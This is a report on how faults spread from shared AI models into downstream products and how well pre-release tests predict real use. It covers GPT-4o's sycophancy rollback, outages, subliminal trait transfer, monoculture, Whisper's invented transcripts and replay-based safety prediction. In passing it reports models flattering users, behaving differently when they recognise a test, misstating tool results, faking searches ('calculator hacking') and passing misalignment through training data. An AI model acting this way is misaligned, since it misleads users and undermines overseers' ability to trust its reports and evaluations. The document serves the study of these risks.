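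The same research looked at programming competitions in which organisers show entrants their scores on one set of data, then rank them on a hidden set. Where the entries were more alike, scores fell further on the hidden data. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a shared habit can look harmless until conditions change and everyone who has it does badly together.

### A change of version

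A developer can also introduce a new fault into a model that people already use. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that its answers put pleasing users ahead of honesty. The model even validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a sycophantic model update got past the company's tests. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting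 sycophancy.

The new version did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. The tests that could block a release on safety grounds dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of real users, who seemed to like it. But this trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem, so it was poorly suited to detecting it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

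The release reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At that scale, even a fault that gave only one user in 10,000 a dangerous answer in a week would affect 50,000 people, while a trial with 10,000 users would on average have produced one case.

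OpenAI's two statements cover only ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the update changed other companies' products. Integrators can often protect themselves by choosing a dated version of a hosted model, which stays the same until the developer retires it. They can then test the next version before they switch. A product that always uses the latest version changes whenever the developer changes the model, possibly without the integrator noticing.

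### Lost access

A model can also fail its users by becoming unavailable. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, from its model Claude. More than 60 employees lost a tool they used every day, along with their conversation histories and integrations with other software. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes Anthropic's message, according to which automated systems had detected signs of policy violations and staff had reviewed them. Anthropic's message didn't specify which policy Belo had broken, and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

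Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Belo got its access back after 15 hours, following a public complaint by its executive Pato Molina. Molina said the suspension had apparently been a false positive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes the 60 accounts as downstream of Belo, but the press reports indicate they belonged to its own staff. The case therefore shows how completely one company can depend on a supplier's decision, not how many products can fail together. However, a mistaken rule in the same automated system could cut off many customers at once.

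A technical fault at Anthropic caused errors in another company's coding tool, Cursor, for two hours and 14 minutes on 3 September 2026, according to Cursor's notice, copied in Pingoru's *Elevated errors for Anthropic Models* (2026). The fault affected five Claude models, so switching between them would not have been a reliable workaround.

Switching to another developer might not have helped that morning either. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok also had outages at overlapping times. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". Four months earlier, Anthropic had agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus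 1* (2026). A link between the Anthropic and SpaceXAI outages is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and OpenAI's may have been a coincidence.

A failure in shared infrastructure can take down several of a developer's services at once. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider. The outage disrupted ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface that other businesses use. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against attacks then disrupted it again.

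The obvious protection is a second supplier, ideally one that uses different data centres. Molina advised companies never to rely on a single supplier, but he also pointed out that using several means staff need more training and their conversation histories end up in different places. An integrator also has to test its product on both models, because a prompt that makes one model safer may do little for another, as Gupta and colleagues found.

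### Traits passed on through training data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This is cheaper than paying people to write examples, but it can spread obvious faults such as factual errors. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also pick up the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning.

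In one experiment, researchers told a small OpenAI model that it loved owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and used the rest to train a fresh copy of the same model. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and about 60% of the time afterwards. A model with emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on insecure code, also passed this behaviour on through number lists, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

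The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason why a shared base model matters. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever those outputs are about.

Later in 2025, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few tokens that teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Training without those tokens mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. Training data is often mixed and rewritten, so a trait is less likely to survive in it than the owl experiment suggests.

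Researchers planted the traits in these experiments, so we can't infer from them how often real products acquire faults this way. The risk is most plausible when companies fine-tune copies of the same popular model on text that other copies generated. Reading the text for bad content would not reveal the problem, but a record of which model wrote it would at least show that a transfer was possible.

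### The monoculture argument

A related problem is algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can leave society worse off even if the algorithm is better than anything each organisation could use instead. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises the reason, which is that the organisations make correlated errors.

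In an invented example, two companies each hire one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is strong. Each company is equally likely to choose first. A company's own reviewers pick the strong applicant half the time if she is still available. Both companies could instead buy the same algorithm, which ranks her first 60% of the time, second 12% and last 28%.

| Who uses the algorithm | Company A hires her | Company B hires her | Either hires her |
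|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37.5% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only A | 46.5% | 35% | 81.5% |
| Both | 36% | 36% | 72% |

Suppose companies A and B are hiring from the same pool, which includes one strong applicant, and each can buy the same algorithm to rank the applicants. If B doesn't have the algorithm, buying it raises A's chance of hiring the strong applicant from 37.5% to 46.5%. Once A has it, B gains slightly by buying it too, but both then do worse than if neither had bought it. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the strong applicant last, both companies pass her over, whereas separate reviewers would have given her a second chance.

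In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues studied how this could affect applicants. They were worried about outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get the same result from every organisation. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will refuse about one in 3,000 of these applicants. If they use the same model in the same way, all five will refuse one in five. An audit of one lender would miss the difference because its error rate is the same in both cases.

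Building products on different models doesn't necessarily prevent them from sharing errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. As models improve, a second supplier may therefore protect better against outages than against mistakes.

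How much of this agreement is excessive depends on the baseline. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo (2026) argues that measuring monoculture requires choosing what independent models would look like and which models and questions to include. If one wrong answer is especially plausible, even unrelated models will often choose it, so 60% is a poor measure of how much the models influenced one another. But it makes no difference to someone refused by two lenders whether the lenders' models share training data or independently make the same plausible mistake.

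Raghavan has since become more sceptical about the harm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the common objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive, and they doubt that it makes it more likely that someone will be shut out everywhere. The hiring example gives this doubt some support. With two jobs and three applicants, one person goes without a job whatever the companies use, so a shared algorithm only changes who that is. This argument is weaker for loans or benefits, where a lender or agency can approve everyone who qualifies and a shared mistake can increase the number of people refused.

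*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that many tasks have several models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. For such tasks, organisations can use different models without making more errors overall.

### Fixing a fault once for everyone

A shared model also has a large advantage, because its developer can correct a fault in every product at once. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. If 100 companies had each trained a model with the same fault, each would have had to find and fix it separately, and some never would have.

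Faults can also be easier to find in a shared model. Suppose a fault affects one use in 10,000, and 100 products each have 10,000 uses a month. The company behind each product sees about one case a month and may dismiss it as bad luck. Across all the products there are about 100 cases, which is enough to reveal a pattern if somebody collects the reports. A widely used model also justifies far more testing than any one of 100 small models would.

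The advantage is weaker when the developer can't reach every copy, as with downloadable models, or when integrators have fine-tuned their own versions. A correction can also introduce new problems, which then reach every product at once. In the sepsis tool example, an update that improved the model overall caused harm at several hospitals because the new version handled a few medical terms worse.

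Suppose more testing cuts the shared model's monthly chance of failure from 1% to 0.5%. Average failures across the 100 products then fall from one a month to one every two months. But all 100 still fail together about once every 17 years, which would practically never happen with unrelated faults. For meeting notes, the lower average is clearly worth the risk of simultaneous failure. For hospitals or payment systems, simultaneous failure does far more harm than the same number of failures spread over time, so the shared model is a good choice only if they can keep working without it.

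### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act recognises that a model's risks can spread in this way. Under Article 3, a systemic risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". It must also be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Finally, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of its effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk.

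A dangerous fault in a leading model meets the last condition if thousands of products inherit it. But the risk must also come from high-impact capabilities. An older, cheaper model that drafts letters in thousands of clinics could make the same dosing error in all of them and still fall outside the definition. An outage at a data centre could also fall outside it, since losing access to a model has little to do with how capable the model is.

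Hugging Face, which runs the largest platform for sharing models, raised a similar concern in *EU AI Act* (2024). It objected that the first draft of the Code of Practice concentrated on remote dangers and malicious users. It thought large-scale harm would come mainly from unintended failures, as companies deployed immature products everywhere. One of its examples was a worldwide outage caused by faulty AI-written code, similar to the one in July 2024, when a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. Another was people harmed by the combined errors of several AI systems.

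Hugging Face argued that the Act itself was broad enough to cover such cases, since its recitals mention major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors. The final Code of Practice always requires developers to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but ordinary errors that many products share are not among the four they must always assess.

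The Act is even harder to apply to correlated errors across different developers' models, because it requires each developer to assess systemic risk for its own model. If five lenders use five different models and all refuse the same creditworthy person, each developer could correctly report that its model is no worse than the others.

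## How well do tests of a model predict what happens in use?

Developers judge a new model's risks mainly from tests they run before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between how AI performs in such tests and how it performs in the real world.

Bengio and colleagues trace part of the gap between test results and performance in use to the tests themselves. Many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, use multiple-choice questions that a model can sometimes answer through a shortcut. Some models can also distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests. Even a sound benchmark can miss a fault. In one study they cite, researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving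 unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models.

How well a test predicts depends on what we want it to predict. A test of the model alone can supply only the error rate in the formula for expected harms, because it doesn't involve a doctor who might catch an error or a patient who might act on one.

### Replaying real conversations

The best evidence that developers can predict a model's behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) started from real conversations with an earlier model. Their software removed identifying details, picked a user's message at random and deleted everything after it. The new model then wrote the next reply.

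Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool had found. If 20 in 100,000 replies were hateful, the researchers predicted the same rate after release. Once the new model was in use, they graded its real replies with the same grader and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

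They compared this method with one of OpenAI's usual tests, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine kinds of forbidden content. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases (92%) and the usual test in seven (54%). Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content. No model had produced any in response to the test's prompts, so the test could not show a change, although the rate in real use rose from 0.8 to 4.6 replies per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

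The simulation had no such advantage with smaller changes. In the other 14 cases, it got the direction right eight times and the usual test did so nine times, both little better than chance.

Williams and colleagues also compared predicted and real rates across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 10 to 100. The real rates ranged from less than 1 to more than 300 replies per 100,000, so a method can reach a high correlation by getting the rough size right. If every prediction were exactly half the real rate, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so a predicted rate of 20 could mean a real rate of 10 or 40, and sometimes 4 or 100.

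The table shows four of the predictions for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning marks as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became more common, and the actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their simulated set-up and the real product. They suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. They estimate that with a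 perfect copy of the product's set-up, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The same model can therefore behave quite differently when the software around it changes, even if users ask for the same things.

The researchers had registered three hypotheses in advance. The first was that the simulation would predict rates better than assuming each would stay where it had been with the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. It was more accurate where behaviour had changed a lot, as with tool results, and often less accurate where behaviour had barely changed, as with untrue statements. The second hypothesis, that the simulation would estimate rates better than the usual test, narrowly passed a statistical test, but the researchers don't treat the result as confirmation because they had corrected errors in their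 analysis after seeing the outcomes. The third was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in more than about three replies per 100,000, and their audit found none.

Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. Asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. The method is much less likely to reveal rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

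The main data left out traffic from the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding tool Codex. Most integrators reach OpenAI's models through the API, so the study didn't cover their products. It also left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The 92% and the 0.91 therefore apply to ordinary ChatGPT conversations and don't measure how often a clinic's letter-writing assistant will make things up.

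A separate experiment, closer to products that use tools, took about 120,000 Codex sessions from OpenAI's own staff and had a second model simulate the tools' responses. A judge then tried to pick the real session from a pair of one real and one simulated. When the second model could consult the original session, the code and past tool results, the judge chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Without these aids, the judge chose it 11.6% of the time. This shows that developers can realistically simulate work with tools, at least for sessions whose code they have.

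Integrators could use the method themselves by replaying logs of their own product, if they have permission to use them, before switching to a new model. A product that hasn't launched has no logs, but public conversations are a partial substitute. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which other researchers collected in 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

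### One model, two ways in

Outside researchers usually test a model through the API, which lets them send thousands of questions automatically, but the public mostly uses a chatbot. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the API and the chatbot give the same answers. They put each of 50 health questions from an online medical service three times to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, both through the API and through ChatGPT. They matched the settings as closely as they could and used no memory or personal data.

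The API and ChatGPT answers had similar medical content. The researchers measured the share of clinical ideas, such as diagnoses and tests, mentioned in either of two answers that appeared in both. For GPT-5.3, this overlap averaged 65% for two answers obtained the same way and 62% for an API answer and a ChatGPT answer. Most of the variation between API and ChatGPT answers was therefore also present between answers obtained the same way.

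The way the models answered differed much more between the API and ChatGPT. GPT-5.3 asked the user for more information in 54% of answers through the API and 76% in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, asking in 77% of answers through the API and 52% in ChatGPT. A correction based on GPT-5.3 would therefore have made the estimate for GPT-5.4 worse.

Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health chatbots to give researchers an API that reproduces what consumers get. This would help researchers audit ChatGPT, but a clinic's assistant has its own system prompt and documents, so its integrator would still have to test that assistant separately.

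### When people use the model

A model that can produce the right answer may still fail to convey it to the user. Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 UK adults, first reported in 2025 and published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, then had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

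When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a model.

Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed, and they often failed to pick the right condition when the model mentioned it among several. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, but the results didn't predict how real people would do. The models tested were from 2024, and a newer one that asks more questions might do better. But Pu and colleagues found that how often a model asks questions depends on its version and on whether people use it through the API or ChatGPT.

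The problem also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from a widely used benchmark. It compared the accuracy of two models answering alone with the accuracy of people who could chat with them, based on answers from 650 paid participants in the main study. Across questions, the correlation between the models' accuracy and people's accuracy was only about 0.45. If the model's accuracy alone had determined people's accuracy, the correlation would have been about 0.9, short of 1 only because of random variation.

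Tested without users, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When people used the models, the gap was nine points if they went straight to the chatbot and five if they tried the question themselves first. GPT-4o's advantage shrank because people asked unclear or incomplete questions and caught some of the weaker model's mistakes. A company that pays more for the better model may therefore get a smaller improvement than it would expect from the benchmark.

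The answer format of a benchmark also affects how well it predicts results in use. When Chang and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter, as many benchmarks do, the models' accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 points. When the models could answer freely, the difference fell to 10 points. Making the test more like real use therefore roughly halved the difference at almost no cost.

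Experts get more out of a model than the public does, but they can also trust it too much. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought none of the model's sources supported its advice, and only 35% of the time if at least one seemed to.

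Supporting sources also raised physicians' acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. An integrator that adds citations may therefore raise average accuracy but lower the share of errors that doctors catch. Part of the difference may come from the advice itself, because the physicians judged the sources and may have rated them more favorably when the answer was convincing. Either way, a test of the model without physicians would not have revealed the difference.

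Tests of a model alone can overstate dangers as well as benefits. Leading models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help a novice make a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

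The main measure was whether participants completed three tasks that together simulate making a virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. For example, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences for another task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

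So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models are also more than a year old, so the result doesn't show how much current models would help. Still, the trial shows why a benchmark score is better for warning of a danger than for measuring how much a model would help a novice.

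### Who is asking, and for what

The same answer can be safe for one person and harmful to another. Advice to start running may suit a healthy student but not someone with heart disease. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Professionals in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another AI model then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

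Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". The same answers scored 5 or 6 for clients with low vulnerability, but only 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. In the formula, the chance that an answer does harm had changed, and a test that assumes an average user can't detect that.

Describing the client's circumstances in the question didn't close the gap in a second experiment by Kempermann and colleagues. They added up to five facts about the client, trying both the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention and the facts that professionals considered most important. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the researchers didn't check the AI judge against a large set of human ratings, and details of a client's troubles may lead the judge to score any answer lower. But the drop for highly vulnerable clients appeared with all three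 models and both subjects.

The purpose of a question can matter as much as who asks it. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models warn that a correlation may not show a cause. In one of his six scenarios, a firm wrote reports in 40% less time after adopting AI, but it had also changed how it worked. He asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, either to examine such data academically or to advise managers on what to do. Each model answered each type of request 60 times, for a total of 480 answers.

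In the academic form, between 91.7% and 100% of answers named a specific problem, such as another possible cause. In the practical form, only 6.7% to 18.3% did, and most of those were answers to the scenario about how the firm should judge the matter. The other five scenarios were requests for help with proposing or explaining a course of action, and just one in 200 answers to them named a problem.

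The comparison isn't quite even, because the academic form told the models to think about causes, but many benchmarks also ask directly for the skill they measure. The models had the skill but rarely used it when a manager wanted a plan. When Okumura asked them to reconsider in terms of causes, between 71% and 100% of the answers that had lacked a specific warning now contained one. An integrator could build that request into a product for managers if it tests the product with managers' questions and notices the problem.

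### Invented sentences in medical transcripts

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-recognition model that anyone can download. OpenAI described it as close to "human level robustness and accuracy" (Burke and Schellmann, 2024, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*). It is generally accurate, but it sometimes writes whole sentences that nobody said.

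Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, ran more than 13,000 short clips from AphasiaBank through the speech-to-text model Whisper. AphasiaBank is a research collection that includes recordings of people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to speak or understand language. About 1% of the transcripts contained an invented phrase or sentence, and 38% of these inventions (about 50 transcripts) were harmful, for example because they described violence or made up a connection between people. Inventions were more common when speakers left longer pauses, so people with aphasia were affected more.

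The word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, can easily hide such a fault. It is the number of words that a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If each clip has 25 words and one transcript in 100 gains an invented sentence of ten words, the error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer could offset that rise by getting the model to spell names slightly better, although inventing a medical treatment is a very different error from misspelling a name.

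By then, hospitals were using Whisper. IT Brew (2024) reported that an Associated Press investigation found about 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems in the US had a note-taking tool based on it from the company Nabla. Microsoft and Oracle also offered Whisper in their clouds, and people had downloaded one version more than 4.2 million times in a month, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's guidelines advised caution in high-risk domains, but the company couldn't enforce that advice on downloaded copies. Nabla's tool erased the original audio for what the company called "data safety reasons", according to Slashdot's *Researchers Say AI Tool Used in Hospitals Invents Things* (2024), so a doctor who suspected an error had no recording to check it against.

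Estimates of how often Whisper invents text vary widely. A researcher at the University of Michigan told the Associated Press that he had found invented text in the transcripts of about 80% of his recordings of public meetings. This may be consistent with the 1% figure, because longer recordings are more likely to contain an invention. If each short clip independently has a 1% chance of containing one, a recording as long as 160 clips has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 80%, and a medical consultation as long as 60 clips has a 45% chance. A clinic that took 1% to be the share of its consultations affected could therefore greatly underestimate the problem.

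The type of audio matters even more. In 2025, Barański and colleagues found that a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same version on a different set of recordings without speech, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026). Neither figure gives the rate for a clinic, where a doctor may type in silence for a minute and then ask another question.

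The fault still exists, and Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (September 2026) notes that developers trained newer models, including Distil-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper had written. A fault in Whisper can therefore reach products that don't use Whisper. Repairs are improving. Aparin and colleagues cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it processes sound, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. An integrator can also remove silent stretches before the audio reaches the model.

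All these rates are for Whisper itself. A medical product may use a modified version, and a language model may then turn the transcript into a letter. This step can remove an invented sentence or make it sound more plausible. To learn the rate for its own consultations, a clinic would have to compare a sample of recordings with the finished letters, which it can do only if the product keeps the audio long enough. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the 2024 study, calls for audits designed together with the communities affected, again using people with aphasia as the example.

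### Does a biased model make a biased product?

Researchers can measure bias in a model itself, such as how closely it associates "nurse" with "woman", or in a finished task, such as how often a hiring tool misjudges women. A developer could measure bias in the model once for all its customers, which would save a lot of work if the result predicted bias in finished tasks.

Early results were discouraging. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They compared intrinsic measures of bias, taken from the model itself, with the bias that appeared when the models were used to detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. They found no correlation that held reliably across tasks and languages.

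In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Steed and colleagues reduced bias in a language model, then fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from short biographies or to detect toxic comments. The reduction made little difference to how unfairly the fine-tuned model treated different groups. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained the unfairness better than bias in the original model did.

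Both studies used older methods in which developers trained a separate model for each task. Integrators now often prompt a general model without changing its weights, and more of the bias then seems to carry over. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues compared models' biases before and after adapting them with prompts. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender in a pronoun task, and at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion in question answering. Popular ways of prompting a model to be fair didn't reliably stop the transfer.

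A bias score can fail to predict bias in a different task. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compared three standard measures of gender bias, based on single words, with bias in longer texts such as bedtime stories and language exercises, and found no significant correlation. The standard measures were no better than chance at identifying the model that wrote the least biased stories.

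These results can be reconciled because the studies changed different things. Sivakumar and colleagues changed the prompt but kept the weights and the kind of task the same, while Steed and colleagues changed the weights, and Lum and colleagues changed the task. A developer's bias score is therefore most useful to an integrator that uses the model unchanged for a task similar to the test. A test about pronouns is a poor substitute for comparing a clinic's referral letters about patients who differ only in sex or ethnicity.

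### Which results carry over

The table gives a rough guide to how far someone downstream can rely on a result from upstream.

| Result of a test | How well it carries over |
|---|---|
| What a model knows or can do | Fairly well to a product that gives it the same information, but poorly to what people achieve with it |
| Which of two models is better | The order may hold, but the gap can shrink a lot when people use them |
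| Whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common | Well for large changes in ChatGPT, hardly at all for small ones |
| How often a model misbehaves | Within a factor of two to five in ChatGPT, but unreliable with different inputs or tools |
| How cautious a model is, or how often it asks questions | Poorly, because it varies with the wording, the purpose and the way people reach the model |
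| How biased a model is | Well through a new prompt on a similar task, poorly through fine-tuning or to a different task |
| How safe an answer is for an average user | Poorly to vulnerable users |

Suppose a developer reports that 1% of its new model's answers contain invented statements, down from 3% for the old model. The clinic's integrator can reasonably expect fewer invented statements in the letters, because the change is large. It shouldn't expect a rate of 1%, since the letters depend on recordings, templates and patient records that the developer never tested. It can measure its own rate fairly cheaply by running both models on the same few hundred consultations. But a test without doctors can't show whether they will catch fewer of the remaining errors once they get used to a better assistant.

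## What can a deployer's own assessment not see?

A clinic can test the finished assistant with its own doctors, patients and records, which the developer and the integrator usually can't. But it can rarely check more than a few hundred letters, and the result applies only to the version of the product it tested.

### Rare failures

Suppose the clinic checks 300 letters and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 letters would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So this result doesn't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 500 serious errors in 50,000 letters.

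Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general rule. If a fault affects a share *ε* of uses, and a tester accepts a probability *η* of missing it, then:

tests needed ≥ ln(1/*η*) / *ε*

To reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%, the clinic needs about 3 divided by the fault's rate in tests, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses requires about 300,000 tests. If a doctor took five minutes to check each letter, checking them all would take about 25,000 hours.

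A single clinic probably won't discover such a fault through ordinary use either. A clinic with 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of encountering it. Across 1,000 such clinics, we can expect 100 cases. About 900 of the clinics will see none, and nearly all the others will see exactly one.

These calculations assume that the test letters resemble the real ones. Suppose the assistant writes a faulty letter whenever a patient speaks through an interpreter. Interpreters appear in one in 1,000 test consultations but in one in five at a particular clinic. There is a 74% chance that 300 test consultations include no interpreter, in which case the faulty assistant looks the same as a sound one. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any estimate of the risk in use based on such tests has an average error of at least:

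(*δ* × *L* / 4) × (1 − *ε*)^*m*

Here *δ* is the share of triggering cases in real use, *L* is the extra harm in those cases, *ε* is their share in the tests and *m* is the number of tests. If all letters involving an interpreter are faulty and no others are, *L* is 1 and the average error is at least 3.7 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses to analyse the results. A clinic can avoid much of this problem by testing on its own consultations, at least until its mix of patients changes.

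Asking each question only once can also hide failures, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five downloadable models. With randomness switched off and one answer per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With normal randomness and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could also change the risk: another model, Phi-4, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

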